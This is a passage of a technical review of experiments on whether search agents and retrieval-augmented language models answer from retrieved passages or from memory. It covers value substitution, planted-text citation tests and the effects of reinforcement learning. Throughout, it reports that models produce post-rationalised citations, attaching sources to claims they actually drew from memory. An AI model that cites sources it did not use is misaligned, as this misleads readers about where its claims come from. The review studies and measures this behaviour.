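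Scores were much lower than on BrowseComp. The paper puts the drop at roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of about 29. To check whether the new questions might simply be harder, the researchers had a separate group of people attempt both sets using web search. Participants had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is a good control, but the two sets may still differ in ways that affect agents more than people, such as how well the agents' search service indexes obscure new pages.

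It is harder to establish how much of the drop comes from lost memory. If memory had inflated the old scores, the models with the best closed-book results should have fallen furthest, but this pattern is weak among the six models in the blocking experiment. MiniMax M2.5 had almost twice GLM 5.1's closed-book score but fell slightly less, by 32.4 points against 34.1. A model that doesn't know the answer can also use what it does know to decide where to search, and closed-book accuracy does not measure this.

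Old rankings still partly predict performance on the new benchmark, so the claim that they no longer do is too strong. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Some models did change rank considerably. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models, at 51.4%, but scored higher than five of the others on the new questions, at 37.6%. The new benchmark will become less useful over time, because later models may train on the pages that contain its answers.

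### When agents miss the key document

Liu and colleagues left the collection intact and looked at which agents found the gold documents on their own. They ran six open-weight agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same tools and retriever. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved gold evidence and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Because agents were compared within each question, differences in question difficulty alone cannot explain the gap.

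Agents that missed the gold document were right 2.2% of the time, while models answered 26.1% of the questions from memory in the closed-book tests. Much of this gap disappears when the scores are compared on the same basis. The 2.2% counts single runs, but the closed-book score allows four attempts and corresponds to somewhere between 6.5% and 26.1% per attempt. The 366 questions are also not a random sample. A model that knows an answer can search for it by name and will often find the gold document, so the runs that missed it contain fewer cases where the model knew the answer.

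The closest match in *LiveBrowseComp* is its blocked condition, in which agents also search without ever seeing the key document. The 6.2% there corresponds to between 1.5% and 6.2% per attempt, a range that includes 2.2%. Both experiments used the same retrieval model and tested GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but their prompts, judges and limits differed. Both results suggest that an agent rarely answers correctly when its search misses the key document, whether an experimenter hid the document or the agent failed to find it.

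Liu and colleagues go too far in treating the 2.2% as a bound on closed-book answering. If unsuccessful searching makes agents drop answers they could have given without it, as the blocking experiment indicates, then the 2.2% measures what remains after a failed search, and the model may have had more in memory at the start. They are more careful about the 73.8%, noting that their comparison cannot separate skill in writing queries from queries informed by prior knowledge. An agent that recalls the answer and confirms it with the gold document counts towards that figure just as much as one that discovers the answer there.

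The 73.8% is compatible with the finding that agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, because *LiveBrowseComp* scored each retrieval and Liu and colleagues scored each answer. BrowseComp-Plus has about six evidence documents per question, so an agent could retrieve all six, use two and still answer correctly.

### Supplying an answer or a passage

Pagadala and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge by putting an answer into the conversation as a hint before the agent searched. They ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron on 100 questions with no hint, a wrong hint or a correct one. The wrong hint was usually the wrong answer the model had given from memory, worded as an uncertain guess.

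With a correct hint, the share of gold documents that Qwen3.5 retrieved rose from 50.4% to 57.9%, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 46%. Nemotron's share rose from 24.6% to 35.2%, and its accuracy from 13% to 34%. So knowing the answer makes its source easier to find, which could explain some of the advantage that Liu and colleagues observed. But even when given the correct answer, both agents failed to return it in more than half of their runs. This resembles the loss of remembered answers under blocking, although some of these failures were runs that ended without a properly formatted answer.

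Retrieving more gold documents did not reliably improve accuracy. When Pagadala and colleagues increased the results per search from five to 20 for agents given a wrong hint, the share of gold documents retrieved rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by an estimated 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). Across Liu and colleagues' six agents, however, accuracy and evidence retrieval had a correlation of 0.99. Better agents may both find more evidence and use it better, in which case improving retrieval alone would raise accuracy less than the correlation suggests.

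A smaller experiment, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, controlled what reached the agent. Placing the gold page first in the initial results made it visible every time, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, though the Nemotron gain was statistically uncertain. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy much more, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage.

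Adding a passage avoids the main weakness of ablation. The model had answered all these questions wrongly from memory, so memory alone was unlikely to be enough, and a right answer that appears with the decisive passage very probably came from it. The larger study without search tools showed even more clearly that the models would revise their answers. With the answer in the supplied passages and their own earlier error stated confidently in the conversation, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss were still right 93–95% of the time. Nemotron was right less often, at 73.2% with no hint, 57.2% with a confident wrong hint, and 40.3% when a user insisted on the error.

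Those results say little about correct memories, where the model has nothing to revise and a post-rationalised citation is hardest to detect.

Nemotron's search runs also show that a wrong or missing answer does not prove an agent ignored its evidence. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its context from the start, Nemotron searched until it reached the 20-round limit and returned no answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave an answer in the required format.

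## Changing what the documents say

When a retrieved page and a model's memory agree, the answer does not show which one the model used. Value substitution replaces a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one, and the experimenter checks whether the model reports the false version or the one in its memory. Unlike deleting a page, this method still leaves the model with evidence to read.

### Swapping one year

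Suppose a user asks when the (invented) Harwick Bridge opened. A system retrieves five passages, three of which give the year 1931, and answers "The bridge opened in 1931 [2]." The procedure that Abbas and colleagues settled on would test this claim in four steps:

1. Find a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 1931.
2. Choose a false value, say 1958, and put it in place of 1931 in every passage and every passage title.
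3. Ask the same question again with the edited passages.
4. Check which year comes back. If it is 1958, the claim came from the passages, and if it is 1931, the claim came from memory. If the answer contains neither year, or both, the case is normally undecided.

They drop any case in which the question itself contains the year, because the model could simply copy it from there.

The edit has to reach every passage, because a system that still gives 1931 after a partial edit may well have taken it from an unedited passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) varied the share of passages with a substituted answer. With a quarter of the passages edited, the system gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10%. With half edited, the figures were 46% and 28%, and with all edited, they were 0% and 68%.

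Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then say 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title would be counted as answering from memory. They found the error because human checkers disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Fixing the titles and dropping cases where the question revealed the year lowered the measured rate of answering from memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for one model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for another. Other substitution studies may have overstated their rates if they left titles unedited.

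### The earlier test with names

The method comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They replaced a named answer with another of the same type, so that a passage about the First World War said the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer (p_o) and the substitute (p_s), using only questions it had answered correctly from the unedited passage. Their memorisation ratio is

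M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Like the later procedure, it leaves out answers that match neither version.

Most of the models were versions of T5, a language model that predates the current chatbots, fine-tuned to answer questions from a single passage. One such model had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its fine-tuning set, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers did not occur in that set. The answers it repeated therefore came mostly from fine-tuning, so these results are a poor guide to how often a current model falls back on general knowledge.

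The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar questions as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose when the passages used in training were less relevant, presumably because a model that often trains on unhelpful passages learns to rely on them less.

Longpre and colleagues also added edited passages to the training set. This cut the ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, though accuracy on the training questions themselves fell by about six points. So a model can learn to follow its passages if some of its training passages contradict what it has memorized.

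*FIDES* (2026) describes counterfactual edits as the standard way to measure whether a RAG system stays faithful to its evidence under conflict. Because the experimenter chooses the passages, poor retrieval can't explain the result.

### How often claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied their corrected procedure to five sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, with five retrieved passages per question. These were single-step RAG systems, and the models had not been trained as search agents.

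| Model | Decided claims from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
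| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

Most claims changed to match the edited passages, even when the result was absurd. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages for it. But when asked about the Seljuk Empire, the same model gave the correct founding date, 1037, although the passages now said 1866. It also cited two passages for that date.

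The four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages, so a reader can't use the presence of a citation to tell the two apart. In this test, a reader could find the mismatch by opening the cited passage, because the edit removed the remembered year from every passage. With unedited passages, the cited passage would support the claim even though the model had answered from memory.

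The rate rises with size within the Qwen family, but the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, and the intervals for the three largest overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B had almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly the same size.

Larger models also memorize more facts, which could account for some of the rise. Abbas and colleagues checked which of Qwen2.5-7B's claims it could also produce without any passages. In the substitution test, 13.2% of the 220 claims it could produce this way came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 it couldn't. A bigger model might have a higher rate because it can produce more of its claims without passages, even if it is no more likely than a smaller model to rely on memory for each such claim.

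The prompt also affects the rate. Adding four worked examples of cited answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. The suggested explanation is that examples teach the model to cite more readily, so it has more citable claims to get wrong. That would explain a larger number of memory claims, but it doesn't obviously explain a larger share. Varying the number of retrieved passages between one and ten had no clear effect.

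These rates cover only claims with a number that the procedure could edit. About 70% of ASQA answers contained such a claim. On ELI5, where the answers are long explanations, only 16.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers did, and 4 of the 89 decided claims came from memory. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, 3 of 124 came from memory. Even on ASQA, 19% to 24% of cases were undecided, and the true rate could be higher or lower if those cases differ from the rest.

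### How far to move the year

The size of the edit changes the rate considerably:

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Suppose the model originally read 1931 in the passages. If the edited passages give 1934, it will probably use the new date. If they give 1790, it may reject the date as implausible and answer from memory, and the test would then label the original claim as remembered. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to implausible text, and they regard the smallest edit as the closest to a measure of provenance. The figures of 4.6% and 8.5% are therefore better estimates than the default ones, at least for these two models. Longpre and colleagues saw an extreme version of the same effect when they replaced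 a date or number with a name. Their model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

The test can also miss reliance on memory if a model normally answers from memory and checks the passages only for disagreement. Such a model would switch to 1958 after the edit, so the test would attribute its claims to the passages. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that this kind of checking is common among agents. A low memory rate therefore does not mean that the model first learned its answers from the passages.

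Qwen2.5-14B often questioned the edited value. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates looked unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, a quarter of its total, it gave both the planted value and the true one and objected to the source. All the other models combined produced only six such cases. Such cases were also more common with larger edits, rising from 43 at the smallest distance to 193 at the largest.

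The published rates count these objections as claims from the passages. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Counting them seems right, since the planted year appeared in the answer, but human annotators often disagreed. Three of them checked 120 of the model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic labels 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators chose "memory" and the automatic label was "passages", mostly where the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. If stronger models notice edits more often, this ambiguity will affect a larger share of the results.

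Using real conflicts is one way to avoid implausible text. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes earlier work that replaced synthetic conflicts with real documents that corrected the models' wrong answers. Models updated their answers more often than the synthetic tests had suggested, but less often when the wrong answer they remembered also appeared in the text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, built a larger collection of such conflicts from six question sets. They asked a model each question several times without documents, kept the answer it gave at least half the time, and looked for accurate passages that contradicted it. Two judge models agreed that there was a conflict for about 7,300 of the roughly 52,700 questions.

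In these collections, the passage corrects an error in the model's memory, so they are well suited to testing whether a model will accept a correction. But tool-call hacking is most likely when the model remembers the right answer. To create a conflict in those cases, the experimenter has to make the passage false.

### Finding remembered claims without an edit

Editing passages and asking again requires a second answer for every claim, and few users would want to see that answer. A detector that worked on the original answer would be far more practical. Abbas and colleagues compared ten such detectors, using the substitution labels as the truth. They scored each by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random memory claim above a random passage claim. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

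**Support checks.** Entailment models, classifiers that judge whether one text follows from another, are commonly used to check citations automatically. The main entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six language models, and none of these scores differed reliably from guessing. Three other entailment models did no better overall. Checking only the cited passage, instead of taking the best match among all five passages, gave 0.53 on Qwen2.5-7B.

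The proposed explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This holds in ordinary use, as in the Berlin example, but not in the test on cited passages, where the edit had removed the remembered year from every passage. The cited text therefore contradicted all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's memory claims. A checker that compared years should have caught them easily, but the average entailment score was higher for memory claims (0.33) than for passage claims (0.21). The classifier's scores apparently reflected the shared subject and not the changed date. A more careful judge would probably do much better on this test, but it would not help in practice, where the pages haven't been edited and the years match.

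**Deletion scores.** Other methods remove a passage and measure how much less likely the model is to make the claim. Removing one passage at a time gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67. ContextCite, a published tool that fits a statistical model to many random deletions, had an AUROC of 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 deletions per claim.

The Harwick example suggests why these scores are low. If one of three passages that say 1931 is removed, the model can still read the year in the other two, so the claim stays likely whether it came from reading or from memory. Substitution avoids this problem by making the model choose between 1931 and 1958.

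The best detectors compare how likely the model finds a single disputed word with and without the passages. The claim is suspect if "1931" was already likely without them, but if it became likely only once they were added, the model probably read it there. Two versions of this comparison each averaged 0.79 across the six models. Comparing whole sentences instead lowered the average to about 0.67–0.70, because most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the disputed fact.

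The 0.79 applies only when someone has already pointed to the disputed word. When the detector had to scan every number in the answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and it ranked the right number first in about half the answers.

A deeper problem is that this contrast measures what the model knows. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without passages, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the edited passages. A detector that treats knowledge as a sign of memory use will wrongly flag many of those 191 claims. Its AUROC was only 0.65 among the 220, compared with 0.81 among claims the model didn't know, so it would be less reliable for users asking about familiar facts.

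When the passages were in the context, the probability that the model assigned to the disputed word separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance on five of the six models. This is because the model assigned the year a high probability in both cases. Methods that read attention or other internal activations might do better, but the comparison did not include them.

### When a warning is worth showing

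A weak detector might still be useful if it only adds a warning such as "this claim may not come from the cited source". Whether it helps depends on its precision *P*, the share of warnings that are right, and on *c*, how many times worse it is to miss a remembered claim than to give a false warning.

Suppose the system flags 100 claims. It correctly flags 100*P* of them, and each correct flag saves a cost of *c*. The other 100(1 − *P*) are false warnings that cost 1 each. The net gain is

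100[*cP* − (1 − *P*)] = 100[*P*(1 + *c*) − 1]

which is positive only if *P* > 1/(1 + *c*).

If the two errors are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the precision has to exceed 0.5. The best precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. Of 100 flags at that precision, 45 would be right and 55 wrong, for a net loss of 10. Precision is low largely because the base rate is low. When nine claims in ten come from the passages, even a detector that ranks claims fairly well will put many sound ones near the top.

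Missing a claim is arguably worse than a false warning, because a missed claim misleads the reader about its origin, while a false warning only prompts an unnecessary check. If a miss is three times as bad, the precision needed for flagging to help falls to 0.25, and the same 100 flags, 45 correct and 55 false, have a net benefit of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80. If a miss is five times as bad, the required precision is 0.17, and flagging 35% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims cut the weighted error total by 46%, the largest reduction in the study.

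The detector accounts for only part of that reduction in the total penalty. About one in five of the claims scored for this model came from memory, so warning on every claim would have a precision of 0.20, which also exceeds the threshold. Per 100 claims, this would replace 20 misses (total penalty 100) with 80 false warnings (total penalty 80), a reduction of 20%. The detector increases the reduction from 20% to 46%. Warning about a third of the claims would also test readers' patience, which the formula treats as a fixed penalty per warning.

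### Agents with a search loop

Value substitution is harder to run on an agent that searches many times, because the agent may change its queries after reading an edited page and find an unedited one. The experimenter would have to replace the true value with the false one throughout the searchable collection, not just in a fixed set of passages edited in advance.

Changing a fact used in the middle of a search can also redirect the rest of the search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returns a passage that names Linda Lingle but not her party, and the agent uses her name in its next query. If an experimenter changed the name, the agent would research someone else, and its final answer might match neither the true party nor any planted one.

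This indirect dependence seems common. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a search tool, without training it to search, and reran its searches with one document missing each time. About 36% of the documents it read were useless to a model that saw only the question and that document, yet removing them made the run worse on a combined measure of answers, next queries and number of turns. Some of this is probably noise, since any small change in the next query can move the score. Still, an agent can depend heavily on a document that does not contain its answer, and a test that substitutes only the final fact would miss this.

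The closest published test on trained search agents appears to be *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), which replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. In one condition, the model had instructions to put severe factual errors into every document. The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. When the documents were false, the agents got almost no BrowseComp-Plus questions right, as one would expect for facts they didn't know.

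On HotpotQA, many answers stayed the same after the documents were changed. The right-hand column below estimates each agent's HotpotQA score by doubling its score over both sets, since nearly all the right answers came from HotpotQA.

| Agent | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, all documents false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (medium effort) | 66% | about 60% |
| ASearcher | 33% | about 23% |
| Search-R1 | 32% | about 21% |
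| AutoRefine | 25% | about 13% |
| DR Tulu | 19% | about 22% |

Search-R1 does not ignore its documents. Over both question sets, it was right 80% of the time with true documents and 10.5% with false ones, and it never declined to answer when they were false. But its 21% accuracy on HotpotQA with false documents is about two thirds of what it could answer there without searching. In the single-step substitution test, Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size and family, kept only 13% of the values it knew.

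These results do not show that training made Search-R1 less likely to change its answer when the documents change. A document can contain severe errors and still give the right answer, a problem avoided by changing only the answer in the document. Some HotpotQA questions ask the agent to choose between two things, so it can be right by luck. Without searching, Search-R1 scored 73% on these comparison questions and 21% on the rest. It was also trained on HotpotQA. The false documents were not written to agree with each other, so agents that searched twice had a reason to distrust them.

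ASearcher's results look most like those of an agent that does not use the documents it retrieves. Across both sets, it answered correctly 16.5% of the time with true documents, 11.5% with false ones and 16.5% with none. However, 42% of its runs with true documents ended without a properly marked answer, so the low score may reflect trouble with the test's format.

Rousseau and colleagues also tested the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy fell from 63% with good documents to an average of 29% across three conditions in which the documents were false, irrelevant or from untrustworthy-looking sites. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. The proportional drops are similar, so there is no sign that search training changed how much the model depends on its documents. The comparison is rough because the average mixes false documents with true ones from untrustworthy-looking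 sites, and Search-R1 did not start from this exact version of Qwen.

### What reinforcement learning does to the balance

A direct answer would require running the same substitution test on one model before and after reinforcement learning. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) note in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that recent studies of conflict in models that can act have not made that comparison. They made it, but in an artificial world without retrieval, using small models trained only on puzzle games.

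In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The key fails on an unchanged lock one time in five, and one lock in twenty has changed. After two failures, the chance that the lock has changed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²), or 57%, so the hammer is the better choice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right outcomes made the models more responsive to strong evidence and less so to weak evidence. After two failures, the probability they gave the hammer rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when the key was still the better choice, it fell from 22% to 10%.

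The result reversed when the models had rarely seen anyone switch. When switches made up at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and training reduced the hammer's small probability by between a quarter and a half. Training compared attempts within a group, as GRPO does, so the models could learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switched and won.

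A search agent may face a similar condition. It can learn to trust a page over its memory only from groups in which some attempt did so and was right, so it can't learn this from questions it remembers correctly. The analogy is loose, because the largest puzzle model had 85 million parameters and none of the puzzle models read documents. But when a run did learn to switch, it usually did so for all nine rules tested, including some on which it had almost never tried the alternative. If search agents generalise in the same way, a habit of reading learned on unfamiliar questions could carry over to familiar ones. A substitution test on familiar facts before and after training would show whether it does.

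## Planting text to see what gets cited

The planted-text test examines how the model chooses a passage to cite for a claim. Value substitution tests only where the claim came from. An experimenter takes a few words from an answer the model has already given, pastes them into a document that does not make the claim, and asks the question again. If the model now cites that document, the pasted words were enough to get it cited.

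### The test on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues ran this test in single-step RAG on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the model received five passages of about 100 tokens each. Command R+ first identifies the relevant passages and lists those it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations and writes it again with them, marking the exact words that each citation covers. These marked phrases are usually about four tokens long, which gave the experimenters a short phrase to paste.

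Wallat and colleagues asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. They then appended "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added that passage to the context, and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with documents 1 and 2.

They planted phrases in three kinds of document:

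| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Planted document cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 (70%) | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 (68%) | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 (63%) | 290 (55%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the reruns in which the phrase reappeared. Wallat and colleagues discarded the other reruns because they had no matching statement whose citations could be compared.

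The gap between 12% and 57% probably reflects the subject of the documents. Command R+ had rated the uncited documents as relevant. A passage about *Rocky* that now contains the actor's name looks much more like a source than a speech by Nixon does.

Wallat and colleagues treat a citation of a planted document as a sign of post-rationalisation. Such a citation breaks their condition that irrelevant additions should not change what a model cites for the same statement. The result is good evidence that matching words strongly affect which documents Command R+ cites.

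### What the 57% measures

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues summarised the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, both in their preprint and in the published study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). But the 57% is a share of planted documents (273 of 476) and excludes the citations in the model's ordinary answers. It is also the highest of the three rates. Counting the discarded reruns as not citing the planted document lowers the rates to 9%, 39% and 35%. In the published conclusion, they write more accurately that up to 57% of the insertions led to post-rationalisation.

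Even that wording assumes that a model which cites by matching words must have answered from memory. Suppose Command R+ read "Carl Weathers" in document 1, gave that as its answer, and then cited every document that contained the name. The answer would not have come from memory, and the citation of document 1 would be faithful even though the citation of the Nixon passage would not. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, and cited about three on average. In the *Rocky* example, it cited the planted document in addition to the original ones, so the added citation tells us little about whether the original citations were faithful.

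The test can also miss post-rationalised citations. If a model answered entirely from memory and then cited only documents that state the answer, it would ignore the Nixon passage and pass the test, although none of its citations would be faithful. The rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of post-rationalised citations.

Another check in the published version gives some reason to doubt that memory was the main source. Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited a planted document and asked the question again with only that document in the context. The phrase reappeared in 14–21% of cases, and by their counts in 30–41% when the context held only the originally cited documents.

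This check was meant to confirm that the planted documents did not contain the claim, but it also gives weak evidence about where the answer came from. If Command R+ had been reciting "Carl Weathers" from memory, it could have done so when given only the Nixon passage, yet the phrase usually disappeared. The evidence is weak because the model may decline to answer when its only document is irrelevant, even if it knows the answer. Its wording also varied, and it repeated the phrase less than half the time even when given the documents it had originally cited.

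### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller open models and added a comparison. A model might cite the altered document even without the planted words, so they measured how much the words themselves contribute:

attributable rate = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | words not planted)

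Khan and Bhuyan's baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with five retrieved passages and no search. They prompted the model to use only those passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen does not mark the words that a citation covers, so they planted the four consecutive words with the most characters from the sentence, always at the end of a passage. After the rerun, they found the sentence in the new answer most similar to the original one and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

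In one case, the baseline model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The experimenters then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

The control matters more for some kinds of document than for others:

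- **Relevant but uncited.** The control rate is zero by design. Taking the planted words out restores the original prompt, and the model always picks the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. This was the main test.
- **Random.** Here an unrelated passage replaces one of the five, which could change the citations by itself. Fresh runs without planted words showed that this almost never happened. The models cited the unrelated passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.
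- **Cited for something else.** If any citation in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the experimenters chose passages that the model already cited. With the words planted, the baseline still cited the passage in 79–90% of cases, which looks alarming but is a decrease. If only the matching sentence counts, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though most of these samples were small.

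The last case shows that a rate without a control can be misleading. It does not directly discredit the 55% from Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the same phrase.

In the main test, the baseline's attributable rate was 14.0% on NQ, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three sets draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Khan and Bhuyan also give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they label exploratory. Neither their counts (170 of 1,987 cases, or 8.6%) nor the simple average of the four rates (10.2%) gives that figure.

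These rates are far below 57%, probably in part because of the one-citation rule. Command R+ could add the planted document to its existing citations, but Qwen had to drop the original citation to cite it. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases that Wallat and colleagues would have discarded, and they used a much smaller model. The control cannot explain the gap, because it subtracts nothing in the main test. We don't know how much each of the other differences contributed.

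Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as showing that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. This description has the same problem as the 57%. The baseline may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him and cited that passage faithfully the first time, even though four planted words later moved the citation. Abbas and colleagues found that 8.2% of the same model's claims came from memory in their substitution test, but their figure is a share of claims and Khan and Bhuyan's is the share of citations that moved, so neither confirms the other.

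Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent explanation. The altered passage does contain some of the claim's words, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. For example, the cartoon summary mentions the Joker just before the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the", and together they read almost like a garbled version of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. For 37% of the NQ questions, all five passages came from one document, so the citation may only have moved to another part of the same article.

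Choosing citations by matching words may also work well when nobody has planted text. In Abbas and colleagues' test, when a claim came from the passages and one of the four larger models gave a citation, the cited passage contained the right value 86% to 99.5% of the time. A reader who followed those citations would usually find the fact, however the model had chosen them.

### Does training with search change the rate?

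Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. Search-R1 was trained with PPO, and ReSearch and R-Search with GRPO. Training rewarded all three for right answers, and R-Search also for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether a citation pointed to the passage a claim came from.

The table gives the attributable rate for relevant but uncited passages. The brackets show the 95% interval of the rate for the baseline and, for the agents, the 95% interval of the difference from the baseline in percentage points.

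| Questions | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% (10.4 to 17.8) | 12.8% (−6.9 to +4.2) | 14.1% (−3.9 to +4.2) | 14.7% (−4.6 to +5.0) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2 to 12.0) | 13.4% (−0.5 to +9.7) | 7.5% (−5.1 to +2.3) | 12.2% (−1.4 to +7.3) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8 to 18.2) | 13.8% (−4.9 to +3.2) | 13.6% (−4.9 to +2.5) | 18.6% (−0.3 to +8.0) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8 to 3.9) | 4.1% (−0.5 to +3.0) | 3.6% (−0.7 to +2.2) | 5.9% (+1.2 to +4.8) |

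Eleven of the twelve differences are consistent with no change. The exception is R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate doubled. R-Search's rate was also above the baseline on the other three sets, but when the planted passage came from another question, its increase was not statistically significant on any set.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding right answers does not make citations more faithful, and that the failure was already present in the instruction-tuned model. The table supports the second conclusion well, at least for citations that follow matching words. It supports the first less firmly. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that the study could reliably detect a change of about seven points, which is about half the baseline's rate on NQ, so a smaller improvement there could have gone unnoticed. The RAGTruth results are more informative because their intervals allow a reduction of at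 most about a quarter.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents trained on search questions and the baseline did not. An agent fine-tuned on the same questions without reinforcement learning would have helped. Search-R1's training data also included NQ. The models didn't answer the same questions, either. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions and the baseline to 37%. After Khan and Bhuyan dropped answers in the wrong format, 186 of Search-R1's QAMPARI answers remained, compared with 241 of the baseline's.

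None of the agents searched, which is the largest limitation for our purposes. Khan and Bhuyan turned off their search tools and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in retrieval would not affect the citations. This is a sensible control for studying citations, but tool-call hacking concerns whether an agent uses the results of its own calls, and these agents made none. The results count against the idea that search training creates post-rationalised citations, since the model post-rationalises to much the same extent without that training. They don't show whether training makes an agent more likely to ignore its own search results.

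### The same question with search turned on

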